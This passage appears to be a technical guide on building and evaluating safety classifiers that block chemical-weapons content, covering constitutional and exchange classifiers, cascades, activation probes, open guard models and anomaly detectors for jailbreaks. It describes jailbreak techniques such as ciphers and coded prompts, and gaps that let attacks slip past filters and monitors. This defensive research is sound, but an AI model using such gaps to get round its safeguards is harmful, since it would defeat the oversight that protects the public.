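The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues cannot learn this shortcut because it is not given the prompt. An exchange classifier can learn it, so its developers should test it on matched pairs, such as a question about a banned chemical weapon with a historical answer and the same question with a technical one.

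### Blocking coded exchanges without decoding them

An output classifier that reads only the reply can miss harmful content if the prompt sets up a private code, because the reply may be meaningless without the prompt. The input classifier has to catch these cases, so Sharma and colleagues train it to block any prompt that tries to establish coded communication or asks for a reply nobody could understand without the prompt.

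The rule applies whatever the coded message is about. A user who teaches the model a cipher and then asks for a cake recipe gets blocked, just like someone who asks about a weapon. Under its instructions, the classifier must also flag a conversation too garbled for its subject to be clear. An innocent recipe could in theory be a coded message, but the classifier should flag it only if something about the request is obviously strange.

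A blanket rule is easier to apply than a judgement about the hidden content, because the classifier only has to detect that a code is in use. The chemical-weapons classifiers came from a smaller model than the one they guarded, and a small model may fail to decode a message that a large one can write.

The rule also affects some harmless users. A teacher setting an exercise on ciphers or a novelist inventing a language may find the assistant unusable for the task. The measured rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on ordinary traffic should include such cases, but they would be more common in a product for puzzle writers or cryptography students. An exchange classifier reduces the need for the rule because it can read the prompt that explains the code.

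### The chemical-weapons test

In the main automated test of this method, from 2025, classifiers raised the share of blocked jailbreak attempts from 14% to 95%. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built jailbreak attempts on ten chemical-weapons questions by combining techniques from published research, their own red teaming, and text changes such as translation and ciphers. The 5,681 attempts in the main test used techniques that the team had not used to augment the training data. Some were entirely new, and some specifically targeted systems guarded by classifiers.

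Up to about 280 attempts succeeded despite the classifiers, but no single technique worked on all ten questions. The researchers also tried three filters in which the larger model followed written instructions, one with 32 worked examples. All three caught fewer attacks, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run.

The test used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can study each refusal and try again. The developers also set their thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, and if that included the attempts in the main test, the 95% figure is somewhat inflated. The figure is best read as evidence that the classifiers can handle known questions disguised in new ways.

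The researchers estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on the company's prices and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. The average prompt in the sample was about 19,300 tokens long and the average reply about 600. Prompts therefore made up about 97% of the text the classifiers processed, and almost all of the extra cost came from the input classifier. In a service with short prompts and long replies, the output classifier would account for a larger share. The researchers also assumed that the output classifier processes each finished reply once, so the cost of scoring replies during streaming could differ.

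FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the robustness of safeguards against chemical and other weapons and against cyberattacks varies substantially between providers and between subjects.

### Size, data and the choice of starting model

Sharma and colleagues measured which design choices mattered by comparing how many attacks each classifier caught at a fixed false-positive rate. They trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more attacks. The larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. More training data helped substantially, and a wider variety of augmentations generally helped in an experiment that used only a quarter of the data.

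Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. The researchers offer two explanations. First, the new techniques changed the prompts, which an output classifier never reads, so the replies were not especially unfamiliar to it. Second, the stranger jailbreaks tended to make the guarded model write worse, and clumsy replies may have looked more suspicious. If the second explanation is right, the advantage may shrink as models get better at answering distorted prompts clearly.

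The researchers also compared classifiers built from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One was a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The others were a model trained to be helpful and harmless and a helpful-only model. The base model produced the best classifiers for both prompts and replies. The researchers think assistant training gives a model a concept of harm that conflicts with the narrower definition in the constitution. For example, an assistant might have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, whereas this filter should react only to chemical weapons.

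### Stopping the reply in time

A classifier that correctly flags a harmful reply can still fail if it does so after the user has read the useful part. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with about 10,000 full replies to jailbreak attempts. The classifiers blocked 96.7% of the attempts. The researchers cut each reply caught by the output classifier at the token where its score first crossed the threshold, then had a language model judge whether the text up to that point was already harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

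The classifiers did not block 3.3% of attempts at all. Adding the late stops, harmful text could have reached the user in up to about 4.5% of attempts, although some of the unblocked replies were probably harmless. The judge compared each fragment with an unprotected model's answer, so it may have missed a fragment that contained a single important detail. Stopping a reply early therefore gives less protection than the percentage suggests against somebody who needs only that detail.

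Software around the classifier can also delay stopping a reply. During the bug bounty, a deployment error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Developers should test the complete system with a harmless trigger phrase and check what appears on the user's screen.

Other researchers have designed classifiers for unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) argues that moderators trained on complete replies tend to stop partial ones late, because they judge better with more text. It presents a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies with a label on every token, and a trained monitor that runs alongside the guarded model. *SentGuard* (2026) judges the reply one sentence at a time. Compared with waiting for the full reply, this avoided an average of 64 to 451 tokens of unsafe text, depending on the benchmark. Whole sentences give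 a classifier more context for each decision, but a single sentence of technical chemistry can contain a lot of information, so the system should hold back each sentence until the classifier has passed it.

### How open guard models perform

Most companies have neither Anthropic's models nor its budget, and many will start with an open guard model. Researchers usually rate these guards by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged. A perfect score is 100. On six English benchmarks of replies, Lenin and colleagues report average scores of 68.9 for Llama Guard 4, 81.4 for WildGuard, and 83.6 for both the largest Qwen3Guard and their own much smaller model. *RealGuard* (2026) reports scores for the first three guards that are within about 1.5 points of Lenin and colleagues' scores on every benchmark the two papers share.

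The score for *HaloGuard 2.0* is probably too high, because its developers studied the classifier's errors on those same six benchmarks and generated new training data to correct them. They excluded the benchmark items, but the classifier still received extra practice on the kinds of mistake the benchmarks measure. Even with this advantage, it missed about 30% of the harmful replies in one of the six.

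Guard models differ more in how well they detect deliberate attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several of them on 1,445 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 82% of the harmful prompts, while the Llama Guard models caught between 4.5% and 21.8%.

None of these scores is specific to chemistry, and nobody appears to have published a test of open guards on chemical-weapons content alone. The closest evidence is from biology. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a company blog post, describes a test of six guards on 33 disguised threats and 40 legitimate research tasks. The table shows the results for three of these guards beside their general scores.

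| Guard | Average F1 on general replies (Lenin and colleagues) | Biology threats caught (LatchBio) | Legitimate biology refused (LatchBio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.9 | 76% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 80.9 | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 82.5 | 24% | more than 50% |

Llama Guard 4 had the lowest general score of the guards but caught the most threats. It labels each refusal with a category, and it caught most of the threats under a category for misuse of code, seemingly because the requests included scripts or data files. Its category for weapons of mass destruction came up 34 times on legitimate research and three times on real threats, so it apparently did not detect the threats by what made them dangerous. The guards also tended to refuse legitimate tasks that named a well-known disease, even when the work was plainly defensive.

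GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral accept a written policy from whoever deploys them, so they can apply a chemistry constitution without any training. Both did badly when LatchBio gave them an explicit biosecurity policy. Shieldstral tended to give the legitimate tasks higher danger scores than the threats, so no threshold could have made it an effective filter.

These results may not carry over to chemistry. The test was small, covered only prompts, and included long genetic sequences of a kind that was probably missing from some guards' training data. LatchBio acknowledges that several guards weren't built for these tasks. Chemistry questions are more often written in ordinary prose, which should suit a general guard better. But the tendency to react to alarming names would cause the same problem in chemistry, where many lawful substances are toxic.

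A company that needs a chemistry filter can use an open guard temporarily if it first tests the guard on specialist questions of both kinds. Training a dedicated classifier is the better long-term choice, and the training itself need not take much computing power. The two stages of training for *HaloGuard 2.0* took less than six hours on two high-end graphics processors, although that excludes the work of generating more than half a million examples. Sharma and colleagues found that base models had an advantage, which also suggests starting from one of those, since an existing guard has already learned somebody else's definition of harm.

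## Judging the reply in context, and keeping the cost down

Classifiers that see the prompt and the reply separately can miss harm that is clear only from the two together. Cunningham and colleagues found this weakness in Anthropic's older pair of filters. Their first fix made the defence stronger but more expensive, and most of their later work went into reducing the cost.

Attackers who disguise their requests usually get worse answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when the researchers asked the questions plainly. It scored 49% with one attack technique and 32.3% with another. The gap between those two scores suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces answer quality less, so developers should not count on the loss of quality as a safeguard.

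### Reading both sides of the conversation

A reply such as "Yes, the second one is safer" could be about bicycle helmets or respirators. An exchange classifier can distinguish the two because its input also includes the question.

The classifier scores the prompt before the guarded model starts its reply. As the reply arrives, the classifier processes the new tokens in small batches and scores the conversation so far.

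Processing the whole prompt again for every batch would take a great deal of computation. For a reply of 600 tokens, the average in Anthropic's earlier cost study, batches of 50 tokens would mean processing the prompt twelve more times. Prompt caching avoids this by keeping the intermediate results from the first pass through the prompt, so the system only has to process the new tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues gave their ordinary input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reply as well as the prompt. This needed no special training. They dropped the separate output classifier for simplicity, although a developer with a larger budget could keep it as another layer. They set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

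Red teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt in the newer system as in the older one. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so the models may account for some of the difference. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

Reusing an input classifier may strengthen the tendency to judge the prompt and ignore the reply, so developers who do it have an extra reason to test on matched pairs.

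The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair because it used a model the size of Haiku to read replies as well as prompts. The older output classifier was a smaller language model. Anthropic had estimated that the first version of its filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. If the older pair added the same amount, the exchange classifier would add about 36%. Few companies would pay that much extra for a defence that almost none of their users ever need.

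### A cheap first screen

A cascade saves money because most conversations are obviously harmless. Cunningham and colleagues first run an exchange classifier that is about a third the size and cost of the main one.

A false alarm at the first stage does not cause a refusal, so the researchers could set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. About 10% of all traffic then went to the second stage.

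Suppose the main classifier costs 1 unit per conversation. The small one costs a third of a unit and runs on everything, while the main one runs on a tenth of the traffic:

average cost = 1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.433

The cascade costs 0.433 times as much as running the main classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or about 77%. Any large further saving has to come from a cheaper first stage, because halving its cost would save about 38%, while halving the share of traffic sent to the second stage would save only about 12%.

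The measured saving was bigger than this arithmetic suggests because the researchers also changed other things. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but the updated main classifier, which ran on more efficient software, accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 implied by the rounded figures above. A company that adds a cascade to its existing classifiers should expect a saving closer to a factor of 1.8.

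A cascade also can't stop more attacks than its first screen flags, since the main classifier never sees the rest. If the screen flags 98% of attacks and the main classifier catches 95% of those, the system stops about 93%. In this case the screening seems to have reduced protection only slightly, as red teamers found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate as in the single-exchange classifier.

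Developers also have to decide what the first screen should look for. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to detect jailbreak attempts. They contrast it with the system OpenAI described for GPT-5 in 2025. The first tier of that system was "a fast, topical classifier model" that checked whether the content related to biology.

A topic filter's task is easier, and an attacker has to hide the subject completely to get past it. But it escalates every innocent question on the subject. This would add little cost for a general assistant if only a few conversations in a hundred concerned chemistry. A company that sells software to chemists would send almost every conversation to the second stage. At the costs above, each would cost 1.33 units, more than running the main classifier alone.

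### Scoring the guarded model's own activations

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first screen with a probe, which needs almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to a 2016 paper that used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain. Researchers have since turned probes into safety monitors, which often detect problems earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read the text.

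A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. The probe joins the lists from all the layers into one long list. It multiplies each activation, a, by a weight, w, that it learned in training, adds up the results, and adds a constant, b:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

The result, z, is called a logit. It can be any positive or negative number, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88%, and −2 means about 12%.

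A probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks in the researchers' test set, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

### Averaging over sixteen tokens

A single word can produce a high logit by accident, as "toxic" did in the earlier example about labelling waste. During training, the researchers therefore average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 6, the average is about −2.4, which corresponds to an 8% probability of harm, whereas the high token alone would give 99.8%.

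The average rises when the high logits continue. If they jump from −3 to 6 and stay there, the average turns positive at the sixth high token. Averaging reduces false alarms but causes this delay, which matters in chemistry because a useful detail can be very short. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in the researchers' tests. More attacks got through with no window or a much longer one.

In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average in fixed proportions. It then stores one number per conversation instead of the last sixteen logits.

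### Concentrating the training on suspicious tokens

Every token gets the label of the whole exchange, as with Anthropic's earlier output classifier. If two replies open with the same harmless paragraph about ventilation and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training trains the probe to assign that paragraph about a 50% probability of harm.

The developers of *HaloGuard 2.0* dealt with this by marking where the harm begins in each reply. Cunningham and colleagues avoid that work by letting the probe's own scores decide how much each token counts:

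weight of token t = exp(zₜ/τ) ÷ (sum of exp(z/τ) over all tokens)

L = sum over all tokens of weight × BCE(y, pₜ)

Here z is the averaged logit, p is the probability computed from it, and BCE is the same penalty for wrong estimates used to train the output classifier. The formula for the weights is a softmax, and its temperature, τ, controls how unevenly it spreads them. When τ is close to zero, only the most suspicious token counts, and when τ is very large, all tokens count equally. The researchers set τ to 1.

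The table shows an invented exchange with three scored tokens. The last two columns give the weighted penalties if the exchange is really harmful and if it is really harmless.

| Token | Averaged logit | Probability of harm | Weight | Weighted penalty if harmful | Weighted penalty if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 1.6% | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 11.7% | 0.081 | 0.081 |
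| 3 | 2 | 88% | 86.7% | 0.110 | 1.844 |
| Total | | | | 0.225 | 1.927 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has scored the first token too low, for an unweighted penalty of 2.13. The token's small weight reduces this to 0.034, so training hardly pushes the probe to treat a harmless opening as harmful. If the exchange is harmless, the third token is a false alarm, and it has most of the weight.

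A plain average of the three penalties would be 0.98 in both cases. With the weights, the same scores give a penalty more than eight times as large when the exchange is harmless. This suits a filter that works during streaming, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

A probe that gives every token in a harmful exchange a low score still receives the full penalty, because the weights within an exchange always add up to 1. If the logit is −2 at every token, for example, the penalty is 2.13.

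Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum that Anthropic's earlier output classifier used, whether or not that maximum was introduced gradually.

Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve it. Its labels were graded scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, although simple harmful-or-harmless labels worked about as well. Recomputing the activations during training was faster than storing them, because moving that much data out of fast memory took longer than generating it again. The researchers could also train several versions of the probe at once on the same activations.

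### What a probe costs, and how well it works

For each activation, the probe does one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the dimensions they give for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The probe then needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Even if the guarded model were several times larger, the probe's share of the total computation would still be negligible.

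This estimate leaves out some practical limits. Only the operator of the guarded model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary API can't add its own probe. A probe's weights also fit the activations of only one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model, whereas an external classifier can be reused.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had not used for training. It stopped more attacks than the small first-stage classifier and almost as many as the main one. They acknowledge that attacks may succeed more often than these results suggest, because they counted an attack as stopped if it was flagged at any point in the reply, even after harmful text had appeared.

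The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. This is a serious fault in a chemistry filter, and a good reason to use the probe to escalate conversations and leave refusals to a system with more information.

### Why two imperfect detectors work better together

The researchers used Spearman rank correlation to check how much the probe and the external classifiers err on different cases. It measures how similarly two classifiers rank the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the main external classifier agreed less than the two external classifiers agreed with each other.

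All three were trained on similar exchanges, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. An external classifier starts from the text and has to interpret the conversation from scratch. The probe uses activations from the guarded model, which is usually larger than the classifier and has already processed the conversation. If the guarded model can interpret a disguised request well enough to answer it, its activations should contain some trace of the real subject.

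Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. That is plausible, but the correlation result doesn't test it directly, because the attacks in the test set came from people trying to defeat earlier systems. Someone designing attacks specifically against a probe might do better.

The production system combines the two detectors by averaging their logits:

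final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

In the experiments that led to this rule, the researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used to measure success, which normally makes a result look too good. The inflation here is probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well.

The next table shows the rule applied to three conversations, using invented logits and thresholds. The system escalates a conversation when the probe's logit is above 0 and stops it when the final logit is above 1.

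| Conversation | Probe | External classifier | Final logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | −4 | Does not run | None | Continues |
| A toxicologist's question | 2 | −3 | −0.25 | Continues |
| A disguised harmful request | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | Stops |

The probe alone would have stopped the toxicologist, because the logit of 2 is well above the blocking threshold, and it would have let the disguised request continue. The external classifier corrects both mistakes, but only because the probe's scores were high enough to trigger escalation. A disguised request with a probe logit of −1 would not have been escalated, so it would have got through however high the external classifier might have scored it.

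### The bill for the finished system

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version as a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The table compares the cost of the four systems, with the older pair of filters set at 100.

| System | Share of traffic reaching a second stage | Relative cost |
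|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | No second stage | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | No second stage | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | About 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

The last figure follows almost exactly from the one above it. In the cascade of two exchange classifiers, the second stage checked 10% of the traffic and added about 23% of the 27.8 points of overhead, or 6.4 points. Checking 5.5% would add about 3.5 points, which is the production system's entire overhead, so the probe adds almost nothing.

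The cost depends on how often the probe escalates. For a company whose users are mostly chemists, the escalation rate could be far higher than 5.5%, especially since the probe tends to flag harmless science. If it escalated 40% of conversations, the relative cost would be about 26, still a quarter of the older system's. The researchers also report a 100-fold saving over running the main classifier on everything, but they measured that on red-teaming exchanges, so the figures from real traffic are a better guide for a budget.

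The 3.5% is a share of the older filters' cost. Anthropic puts the increase in the cost of running the model at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. This fits the earlier numbers reasonably well, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

Cunningham and colleagues presented this peer-reviewed work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The cost figures still come from one company's models and software, and outsiders can't reproduce them. Other developers should get the same basic saving, because it comes from reusing computation that any guarded model already performs.

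### What the main developers run in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all list chemical weapons among the risks they manage, but their public descriptions of filters are more specific about biology. A company can include chemistry in its risk policy without running a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry.

OpenAI's filters have covered chemistry since at least 2025. *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the company had added a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" to o3 and o4-mini to detect prompts related to biological and chemical threats. It is less clear whether the GPT-5 system from later that year covered chemistry. If its first tier checked only whether content related to biology, a purely chemical question might never have reached the second tier.

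OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) confirms that the company runs classifiers in production on top of the model's refusal training. It also describes a fixed set of jailbreak tests covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI ran those tests without the production classifiers, so good results would not show how well the classifiers work in chemistry or any other subject.

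Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as one of the domains where severe risk is most likely to arise. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a misuse capability level for weapons of these kinds, and a section on measures to take when deploying a model. These documents are good evidence that Google assesses its models for chemical misuse, but only weak evidence that it uses filters, because a company can respond to a risk with refusal training or limits on access instead.

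Anthropic has published the most about how its filters work, and the published design clearly includes chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested them with questions on the same four. As an example of where it wants to draw the line, Anthropic says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals.

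Anthropic's documents on its deployed models leave more doubt. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model, the first for general use and the second for vetted users. Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, so it uses real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempt from them, a bug bounty, and plans for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. An earlier Anthropic risk report also lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring among the company's measures against known chemical and biological weapons.

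When Anthropic gives specifics, it usually mentions biology. The card's introduction lists biology and cybersecurity among the subjects the general version restricts, and the extra safeguards it keeps from the previous model are biological. Anthropic has said that its protections for Claude Opus 4 addressed all four kinds of weapon, but that biological weapons were a major initial focus because the consequences could be so severe. In an October 2026 update to its safety goals, Anthropic describes that year's bug bounties as tests of its "biological weapons classifiers".

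The system card's tests of dangerous capability have a similar balance, as the automated tests all concern biology. Chemistry appears in the expert red teaming, where two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it the lowest possible score. With so few chemists and such different scores, the exercise gives little idea of how much a chemistry filter needs to prevent.

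Anthropic's deployed classifiers very probably cover chemical weapons to some degree, given the published design and the threat they are meant to address. It is much less certain that they cover chemical weapons as thoroughly as biological ones. A customer who depends on a chemistry filter should ask any of the three companies for results on chemistry questions alone.

Customers should also ask which traffic the filter covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that contractors' conversations ran without those filters for eleven months.

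## Detecting prompts that differ from normal use

To build an anomaly detector, developers collect harmless prompts, turn each one into a score or a short list of numbers, and record the usual range. The detector then flags any prompt whose values fall outside that range.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST THE TYPICAL*, argue for detecting prompts that differ from normal use. They reason that defenders who train a classifier on known harms have to keep extending their list, while an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the classifier has never seen. They also argue that a jailbreak has to depart from natural language to work, which makes it detectable. This second claim is more doubtful, because some jailbreaks read like ordinary prose and an undisguised harmful request may not look unusual.

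Developers often set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for a sample of ordinary prompts. The detector then flags about 5% of ordinary traffic, and more if real users differ from the sample. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

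### Perplexity

The oldest of these scores measures how predictable a text is. A language model reads the prompt and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

The table shows three prompts of four tokens each, with invented probabilities.

| Prompt | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
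|---|---|---|
| "Label the waste bottles" | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.6 |
| A line of specialist notation | 0.1, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 32 |
| Two words followed by random characters | 0.1, 0.5, 0.0001, 0.0002 | 178 |

A perplexity of 5.6 means that the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely options. A threshold of 50 would flag only the random characters, while a threshold of 20 would also flag the chemist's prompt.

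Perplexity detectors work best on attacks that contain gibberish. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) used one as a baseline in *LLM JAILBREAK DETECTION FOR (ALMOST) FREE!* and found that it did much worse on readable attacks. On one group of hand-written jailbreaks, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

The AUC for detecting prompts by their high perplexity fell below 0.03 on prompts written in a cipher. These prompts followed a fixed format with worked examples, which made them more predictable than the harmless ones. The score therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. A detector that also flagged unusually low perplexity would have caught nearly all the cipher prompts, so developers should set a lower limit as well as an upper one.

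### Distance from typical prompts

Perplexity depends on wording, so to compare meanings, a detector can use an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of several hundred or more numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the detector can treat each list as a point in space and measure how far a new prompt lies from ordinary prompts.

Straight-line distance is a poor guide because ordinary prompts vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

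D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the new prompt's list of numbers, μ is the average list for ordinary prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the ordinary prompts' lists, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose each list has two numbers that vary independently, both with an average of 0, and with standard deviations of 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both a straight-line distance of 4 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, because a value of 4 is common for the first number and very rare for the second.

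In one comparison by Ganguly and colleagues, with 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, the AUC was 0.733 with straight-line distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance. The advantage disappeared on six benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, where the AUC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 and was below 0.3 on four. The detector usually rated the harmful requests as more typical than the safe ones.

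Their own detector, T3, looks at a prompt's neighbours. It uses three embedding models and a reference set of harmless prompts. Around each reference prompt it draws a neighbourhood just large enough to contain that prompt's k nearest reference prompts. It draws another around the new prompt, large enough to contain k of the other prompts under test. T3 then takes four measurements:

- whether the new prompt falls inside any reference neighbourhood
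- how many reference neighbourhoods it falls inside
- whether any reference prompt falls inside the new prompt's neighbourhood
- what share of the reference prompts do

With k set to 5, a typical prompt would fall inside about five reference neighbourhoods, and an isolated one might fall inside none. Three embedding models give twelve measurements per prompt, which a statistical model fitted only to harmless prompts combines into one anomaly score.

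Two of T3's four measurements depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. If the batch contains many similar attacks, each attack has close neighbours, so its neighbourhood is small and contains few or no reference prompts. In real traffic, an attack might be the only one in its batch. Its neighbourhood would then have to be large enough to reach harmless prompts, and would probably include reference prompts too, making the attack look more normal. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two measurements, the error rates in their tests rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. T3 may therefore do worse in production than on benchmarks.

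The main version of T3 was trained on about 40,000 prompts from three public instruction collections. Ganguly and colleagues report T3's false-positive rates at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts. On six benchmarks of toxic language, the better of its two versions had rates between 2% and 19%. On six benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the rates for the two versions ranged from 16% to 88%. An appendix gives 1–5% for the jailbreak benchmarks, but the paper's main results contradict it. Existing safety classifiers also had high error rates on the six harmful-request and jailbreak benchmarks, though at least one had a higher AUC than T3 on four of them.

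T3 did far better on policy violations in specialised subjects, with an AUC above 0.99 for computer code, but the harmless prompts in that test came from the general collections. A detector could therefore score well by flagging any code as unusual, without recognising violations. To avoid this flaw, a chemistry test should use harmless prompts that are also about chemistry.

Ganguly and colleagues' most relevant test for chemistry used 46 jailbreaks that present harmful requests as a learner's questions. They trained T3 on 1,250 general harmless prompts and tested it on the 46 attacks and another 250 harmless prompts, where it achieved an AUC of 0.98. The attacks were not specifically about chemistry, and the harmless prompts were not a sample of real students' questions, so T3 may have reacted partly to the academic framing.

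The reported error rate for this test is 4.35%. A false-positive rate on 250 harmless prompts could be 4.0% or 4.4%, but nothing in between. Two attacks out of 46 is 4.35%, so the figure is probably the share of attacks missed at a threshold that passes 95% of harmless prompts. If the main tables use the same calculation, T3 would miss between 16% and 88% of the attacks on the six jailbreak benchmarks while flagging 5% of harmless prompts. T3 is inadequate as the only defence under either reading of the error rates.

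### Scores from the guarded model's activations

T3 uses embedding models that are separate from the guarded model, while other detectors measure distances between the guarded model's own activations. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) does this for models that accept images as well as text. In a first experiment, the researchers fitted a Mahalanobis detector to a middle layer of the open model LLaVA, using 414 harmless examples and no attacks. The detector reached an AUC of 0.994.

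That test was easy because all the harmless examples came from one dataset. The researchers then added harmless prompts on unfamiliar subjects, such as questions about medical images, to a test of JailDAM, an existing detector trained only on harmless data. JailDAM still caught about 95% of the attacks, but its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 95% to 57%. A detector like this on a general assistant could easily flag chemists' harmless questions too.

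The researchers' solution is to measure the distance to known attacks as well:

score = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest attack group

Suppose a chemist's question lies 9 units from ordinary prompts and 14 from known attacks. Its score is 9 − 14 = −5, so it passes. A jailbreak that is also 9 units from ordinary prompts but only 3 from known attacks scores 9 − 3 = 6, so the detector flags it. A detector that measured only the distance from ordinary prompts would treat the two alike.

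Before the detector measures these distances, a small neural network reduces the activations to 256 numbers, chosen to separate harmless from malicious examples. In a test that kept one type of attack out of training, the Mahalanobis version had an AUC of 0.986 on LLaVA. It caught 97% of attacks but also flagged about 15% of harmless prompts. The researchers suggest a stricter threshold for production, though the AUC alone does not show how many attacks the detector would catch at that threshold. The method also needs examples of attacks, and part of the original appeal of anomaly detection was that it did not need them.

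Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, rely on labelled attacks too. They stack the activations from many prompts into a three-dimensional block, with one dimension for prompts, one for token positions and one for activations. Tensor decomposition approximates this block, X, as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X ≈ a₁ ∘ b₁ ∘ c₁ + a₂ ∘ b₂ ∘ c₂ + … + a₂₀ ∘ b₂₀ ∘ c₂₀

In each pattern, *a* holds a weight for every prompt, *b* for every position and *c* for every activation. The symbol ∘ means multiplying one weight from each of the three, for every possible combination. Each prompt therefore has 20 weights, one from each pattern. For each layer of the model, a separate small classifier learns from these weights to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. If it estimates the probability of a jailbreak at more than 0.7, the system skips that layer while the model writes its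 reply.

Kadali and Papalexakis tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training. Skipping layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled replies as blocks, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a proper answer. The jailbreaks used for training and testing came originally from the same public collection, so the result is weak evidence that the method would block new kinds of attack.

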